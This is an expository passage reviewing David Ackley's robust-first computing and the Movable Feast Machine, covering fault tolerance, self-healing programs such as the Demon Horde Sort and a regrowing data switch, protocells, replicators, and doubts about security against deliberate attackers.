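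The short duration of events makes the stricter guarantee, that hardware runs flawlessly or halts, much easier to meet. At the made-up rate used earlier, one undetected error in 10²⁰ operations, about one in 10¹⁴ events of a million operations each would go wrong, however large the machine. A machine with a million processors would still make errors as often as before, but no program would rely on all of those processors having been right, because each needs correct hardware only until its event ends.

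"Tiny" is harder to accept, because the tile's own control program has to enforce the event window's limits. If a fault makes a behaviour program compute the wrong result, the damage stays inside the window. But a fault in the control program could make the tile scramble its entire patch, send bad data to its neighbours or never release a lock. Programmers are therefore trusting the whole tile, which is much larger than a window. This doesn't undermine the case for scalability, since a tile stays the same size when the machine grows, but a robust program has to survive the loss of whole tiles as well as a few wrong atoms.

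Damage can also spread after the event that caused it. If a fault turned one atom into a Fork Bomb, its copies would overwrite everything they reached, even if every later event ran perfectly. The small window limits how far the damage can travel in each event, but neither the tiles nor the language would stop it. Whoever programs the other atoms on the grid has to make them stop it.

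## Programming practices, example programs and what they show

An atom can only stop damage from spreading if its program keeps checking its surroundings and repairing them. Conventional programmers build a data structure once and then rely on memory to preserve it. The Ackleys want programs to keep building themselves as long as they run, renewing their structures at a steady rate, in response to damage, or both. They expect programming to become less like solving logic puzzles and more like farming.

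David Ackley's 2016 summary draws on *Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* and five earlier papers. It shows how two larger programs, a sorter and a data switch, use techniques taken from living systems.

### Repair without runaway growth

In 2013, Ackley and colleagues simulated a wire that heals itself. Suppose a wire is a row of atoms, and each atom's program puts a new wire atom into any empty site beside it. If a fault deletes one atom, a neighbour soon replaces it. But the program also adds wire everywhere else, so it is little better than the Fork Bomb, the element that copies itself regardless of what is there.

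Repair therefore needs a rule about when to stop. The program could fill an empty site only if it has wire on both sides, which would mend a gap of one site but not two. A program that checks further along the row can mend wider gaps, but only up to the size of its event window.

Keeping copies also protects data, but as with triplicated processors, it works best if the copies fail independently. Three atoms side by side are probably on the same tile and will vanish together if that tile fails. Copies further apart are safer, but they may not fit in one event window, in which case other atoms have to carry information between them.

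Ackley calls this kind of relay gossiping. To mark the way to an exit, for example, atoms next to the exit could store the number 1, and every other atom could store one more than the lowest number nearby. Data that always moves towards lower numbers will then reach the exit without a map. The atoms have to keep refreshing their numbers, or data will keep moving towards an exit that no longer exists. DonHopkins quotes the abstract of a study that applied a similar idea to a computer-generated city, using road signs that don't require knowledge of the city's overall layout.

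In an undated online discussion among programmers, *A pretty radical take on the future of programming*, Ackley explained why he finds position so useful. He wrote that "RAM destroyed space", because a processor can reach every memory location directly and none is nearer than another. On a grid, neighbours can share work and compensate for each other when something goes wrong.

### The Demon Horde Sort

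The Ackleys describe three aspects of building larger programs from atoms. The functional aspect is what each element's program does and which elements it interacts with. The spatial aspect is where the atoms are and how they move, since they have to meet to interact. The temporal aspect is the order and speed of the processes, such as a growth phase before normal operation.

The Demon Horde Sort, one of the first programs his group investigated, involves all three. Emitters at the right-hand end of a horizontal channel release Data atoms, each holding a random 32-bit number, and absorbers at the left-hand end remove them. In between, Sorter atoms move the data left. Each Sorter stores the number from the last Data atom it moved. When it moves the next atom, it also tries to shift that atom down if its number is larger than the stored one, or up if it is smaller. Large numbers should therefore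 reach the left-hand end near the bottom of the channel and small ones near the top. DonHopkins compares the machine to a "sorting gas".

If a Sorter has just moved the number 500 and then finds 700, it shifts 700 down and stores it. If it finds 620 next, it shifts that number up, even if 620 is larger than most of the data and belongs near the bottom. A single decision is unreliable, so the sort depends on each number passing through many Sorters.

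A simple model of how many moves a number needs treats the number a Sorter has stored as a random sample of all the data. A number larger than 60% of the data will then move down 60% of the time and up 40% of the time, so after *k* moves it will be 0.2*k* rows lower on average. Chance will scatter it by about √*k* rows. After 25 moves, the drift and the scatter are both about five rows. A number larger than only 55% of the data drifts half as fast and needs 100 moves before its drift matches the scatter. Halving a number's distance from the middle of the range quadruples the moves it needs, so numbers near the middle are the hardest to sort.

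This fits Ackley's report that the results generally improve as the channel gets longer relative to its width. The width sets the resolution, so in a channel 32 rows wide, the absorbers can divide the 4.3 billion possible numbers into at most 32 bands, however long the channel is.

Ackley says that "correctness really isn't an option" here, because the emitters release data unpredictably and nobody can say what the largest number is at a given moment. That is reasonable for a grid with no common clock, but a conventional computer could receive the same numbers one at a time and keep an exact sorted list of everything so far. The Demon Horde Sort shows that atoms with a very limited view can produce a useful overall order, but it doesn't show that the task requires them.

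Two other kinds of atom, DReg and Res, form a feedback system that keeps the density of Sorters reasonable. Biologists call this homeostasis, and Ackley and colleagues listed it in 2013 among their ways of making programs robust. The regulator works so much more slowly than the Sorters that a programmer working out how data crosses the channel can treat the number of Sorters as constant. Conversely, a programmer studying a slow process can assume that any much faster one has already settled into its usual balance. Programmers can adjust the speeds so that they never have to think about both processes at once.

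However, a slow regulator is also slow to replace lost Sorters. If a fault removed most of them, the programmer's simplifying assumption that their number is roughly constant would no longer hold.

### A data switch that grows back

Glue code is the code that connects the parts of a program. One participant in the programmers' discussion defined it as anything that controls where atoms start out. By that definition, the four-port data switch in Ackley's 2016 summary needs very little glue code, because it grows from a single atom.

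A data switch receives packets of data and sends each to the right exit. The paper's switch starts as one atom of switch wall, which builds a box. The box surrounds itself with passive Wall atoms that contain four ports for data to enter and leave. Inside, the switch lays out an evenly spaced grid of routing atoms. These detect nearby ports and exchange information to form gradients, which guide the data to its destination. Each data atom carries 32 bits of content and an eight-bit sequence number, which a receiver could use to reorder packets, though the switch itself doesn't.

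Ackley measured progress in average events per site (AEPS):

| AEPS | State of the switch |
|---|---|
| 0 | One atom of switch wall |
| 1,000 | Fully built, but with a backlog of data |
| 2,000 | Running smoothly |
| 2,500 | Ackley resets three of the four tiles |
| 3,000 | Almost healed |

How long this takes in seconds depends on the hardware. Ackley (2011) defines a tile's average event rate as its events per second divided by its number of sites. A programmer in the online discussion said that the T2, a tile Ackley developed later, has 60 by 40 sites with about 20 events per second at each. At that rate, the switch would be complete within 50 seconds and almost healed 25 seconds after the damage. These times are converted from Ackley's run on four simulated tiles. In 2016 he still hoped to load compiled ulam programs onto real tiles "soon".

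The recovery is impressive, because losing three-quarters of the hardware would stop most programs permanently. But a reset is fairly mild damage, since it leaves empty space for the switch to grow back into. A tile that kept running and sent corrupted atoms to its neighbours would be a harder test. The switch also regrew from the surviving quarter, so it could not have recovered if Ackley had reset all four tiles.

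The reset would have erased any packets on those three tiles, and rebuilding the switch doesn't bring them back. Ackley doesn't report how many were lost. Somebody running a network would care more about how many packets were delivered during and after the damage than about the shape of the box.

The timings are also too coarse to compare healing with building from scratch. The switch was almost healed after 500 AEPS, while the original construction finished sometime before 1,000, possibly well before. Ackley shows six snapshots from one history, and events happen in random order, so another run could go differently. The Ackleys called their sample-program data in the York paper "anecdotal", and the evidence from the switch is anecdotal too.

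A more persuasive experiment would compare the switch with a conventional fault-tolerant design, such as two ordinary switches with one on standby, over many runs. Both designs would get the same amount of hardware and the same faults, and the experimenters would count how many packets each delivered.

### Digital cells and replicators

The box around the switch stays in one place. In 2018, Ackley worked on a harder problem, an object that is larger than an event window and also moves. No single atom's event window covers all of such an object, so its front could easily move away while its back stays behind.

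His solution was C211, a two-dimensional "protocell". Its interior, or cytoplasm, is a loose collection of atoms that use gossip to agree on operations such as moving. A membrane two layers thick surrounds the cytoplasm, partly isolating it and adapting as it changes shape. The membrane atoms store no information about the cell and respond only to what they find around them, much as termites can build a nest by reacting to the mud that other termites have left. This helps robustness because the membrane atoms hold no record that a fault could corrupt.

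Ackley wrote the cell in SPLAT, the extension of ulam in which programmers draw the arrangement to look for and the one that should replace it. A simplified rule for moving one step to the right might look like this, with `@` for the acting atom and `_` for an empty site:

```
@_  ->  _@
```

Ackley says that rules in this style needed very little code for some complicated behaviour, such as splitting a cell in two or fusing two cells. On his website, he describes a successor, C212, and says he hopes such cells will lead to "digital multicellular organisms". He and Elena Ackley also developed ways of tracking the cells' life histories. These cells do more than the switch, but Ackley lists their abilities in his summaries without giving survival rates under damage.

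David Ackley's 2023 paper, "A robust programmable replicator for an indefinitely scalable machine", moved from cells that can split to machines that copy themselves. Moreno, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale*, report that Ackley attached "bar code" labels to his replicators so that he could roughly trace their ancestry. The machine has no central record of births, so each replicator has to carry its own ancestry data.

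Moreno and colleagues independently developed a similar method and tested it on a chip with hundreds of thousands of processors. They ran evolution four times with beneficial mutations and four times without, and the reconstructed family trees differed as they had expected. They also cite earlier work that got good family trees from 96 bits of history per organism. According to the programmers' discussion, an MFM atom holds 96 bits in total. A record that detailed would fill a whole atom, so it is understandable that Ackley's version is coarser.

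Moreno and colleagues cite the 2023 paper among Ackley's work on designing his own hardware, but they don't say whether the replicator has run on physical tiles or how reliably it copies itself.

Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, class simple spreading patterns as trivial replicators because the rules of the grid do all the copying. By that standard, the Fork Bomb is also trivial. Following von Neumann, Sayama and Nehaniv reserve the term "self-reproduction" for replicators that can also pass on mutations. Sayama achieved this in 1999 with "evoloops", loops of cells that copy themselves, collide, mutate and evolve by natural selection. Evoloops tolerate a good deal of damage, partly because of a clean-up rule. When cells reach a combination that the other rules don't cover, they enter a "dissolving" state that spreads through the connected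 structure and erases it, freeing space for healthy loops.

Robust replication on a grid therefore predates Ackley's machine. But Sayama and Nehaniv say that nobody has yet built an artificial self-reproducer that fully repairs and maintains itself as living things do. They don't discuss Ackley's replicator, which is an obvious candidate to test against that standard.

### Cellpond and hidden memory

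Ackley's ideas have attracted programmers outside his group. Andrew Walpole built a version of the MFM that runs in a web browser. The programmer TodePond made Cellpond, a grid-based program that takes "lots of inspiration from robust-first computing". Cellpond uses randomness, so anything built in it has to cope with unpredictable events. Even so, TodePond says Cellpond isn't robust.

Users can split cells, and each split uses more of the computer's memory. Eventually the memory runs out and the program crashes. In the MFM, each site has a fixed number of bits, and a program that needs more has to spread over more sites. If there is no space left, it can't grow, but the rest of the grid keeps running.

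Cellpond is a useful test case because it has a grid, local interactions and random events, and still fails. It lacks a limit on how much one part of the grid can take from the rest. TodePond suggests several fixes, including letting the program refuse a split when memory is short. That would prevent the crash, but every cell would still depend on one shared pool of memory, which limits how large the grid can grow. Making a cell's memory proportional to its area, another of the suggestions, would come closer to Ackley's design because each cell would have its own memory.

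The same test poses a problem for the simulated MFM, which is also a program on a conventional computer. If that computer runs out of memory, the self-healing switch crashes too. Ackley's simulations can show that the switch survives simulated faults, but testing whether the layers underneath survive real faults requires physical tiles.

### Random damage and deliberate attacks

Ackley also expects best-effort computing to improve security. He argues that determinism encourages fragile software and gives attackers "utter predictability". He compares the likely benefit to what sanitation and hygiene do for public health, and doesn't promise a complete cure. The comparison is sensible for accidental errors, since software that checks and repairs itself should suffer less from small faults. It fits deliberate attacks less well, because an attacker can study the defences and choose where to strike.

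Ackley wrote in 2013 that a single random fault is unlikely to corrupt a machine indefinitely, but that with hostile faults such corruption is "a fact of life". Bubble sort, which did so well in his card-sorting experiment when one comparison in ten gave a random answer, shows how large the difference can be. A version that goes through all 52 cards on each of 51 passes makes 2,601 comparisons. Suppose an attacker can control 255 of them, slightly under a tenth, and saves them for the last five passes because bubble sort repairs earlier mistakes. By then the deck is usually in order. If the attacker makes every remaining comparison cause a swap, each pass carries the first card to the end, and the five lowest cards finish at the back. On Ackley's scale, this gives an error of 470, about half that of an unsorted deck.

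A participant called fyr raised the same concern in the programmers' discussion. Fyr had taken "robustness" to mean surviving small random errors, and doubted that it would stop a motivated attacker who knows the system in detail and can build up many harmless-looking errors. Fyr thought that stopping such an attacker would need actual mathematics, usually cryptography. Another participant replied that programmers who can't assume any security boundary have to defend everything actively, which may work better than trusting a boundary that turns out to have holes, but admitted that every project might then have to write its own defences instead of reusing mature ones. A third, Garth Goldwater, recalled a video in which Ackley defeats a self-copying program with a protector that copies itself faster, and asked how anyone could guarantee that the defender would always be faster.

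David Ackley joined the discussion and conceded that he can't offer conventional security proofs, because they assume deterministic execution. He relies on statistical reasoning instead. But fault statistics measure how often things go wrong by chance, and an attacker has no reason to cause faults at those rates.

Ackley's more substantial answer was to restrict what attackers can program. He treats the elements' code as the machine's "laws of physics", which experts would check carefully and rarely change. In a mature system, manufacturers would build those laws into the hardware, and ordinary programmers would only arrange existing elements into new structures. T2 tiles connect at the grid level only if they run the same laws, so a Fork Bomb can't arrive from a neighbour unless it was already possible locally. Researchers can still update the laws on T2 tiles, and Ackley protects those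 updates with conventional cryptography.

This would block the crudest attacks, but it restores a boundary. The cryptographic check is ordinary exact software, and an attacker who gets past it can rewrite the physics. The restriction also wouldn't stop attacks that use only approved elements, such as flooding the data switch with packets or arranging atoms to trigger harmful repairs.

Every connected MFM tile has to run the same elements, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one element can exploit it anywhere on the machine. This uniformity also conflicts with Ackley's earlier work with Stephanie Forrest on making programs differ from one another, which engineers now do routinely, for example by randomising where a program's parts sit in memory. MFM tiles do process events in an unpredictable order, which may hinder attacks that depend on precise timing.
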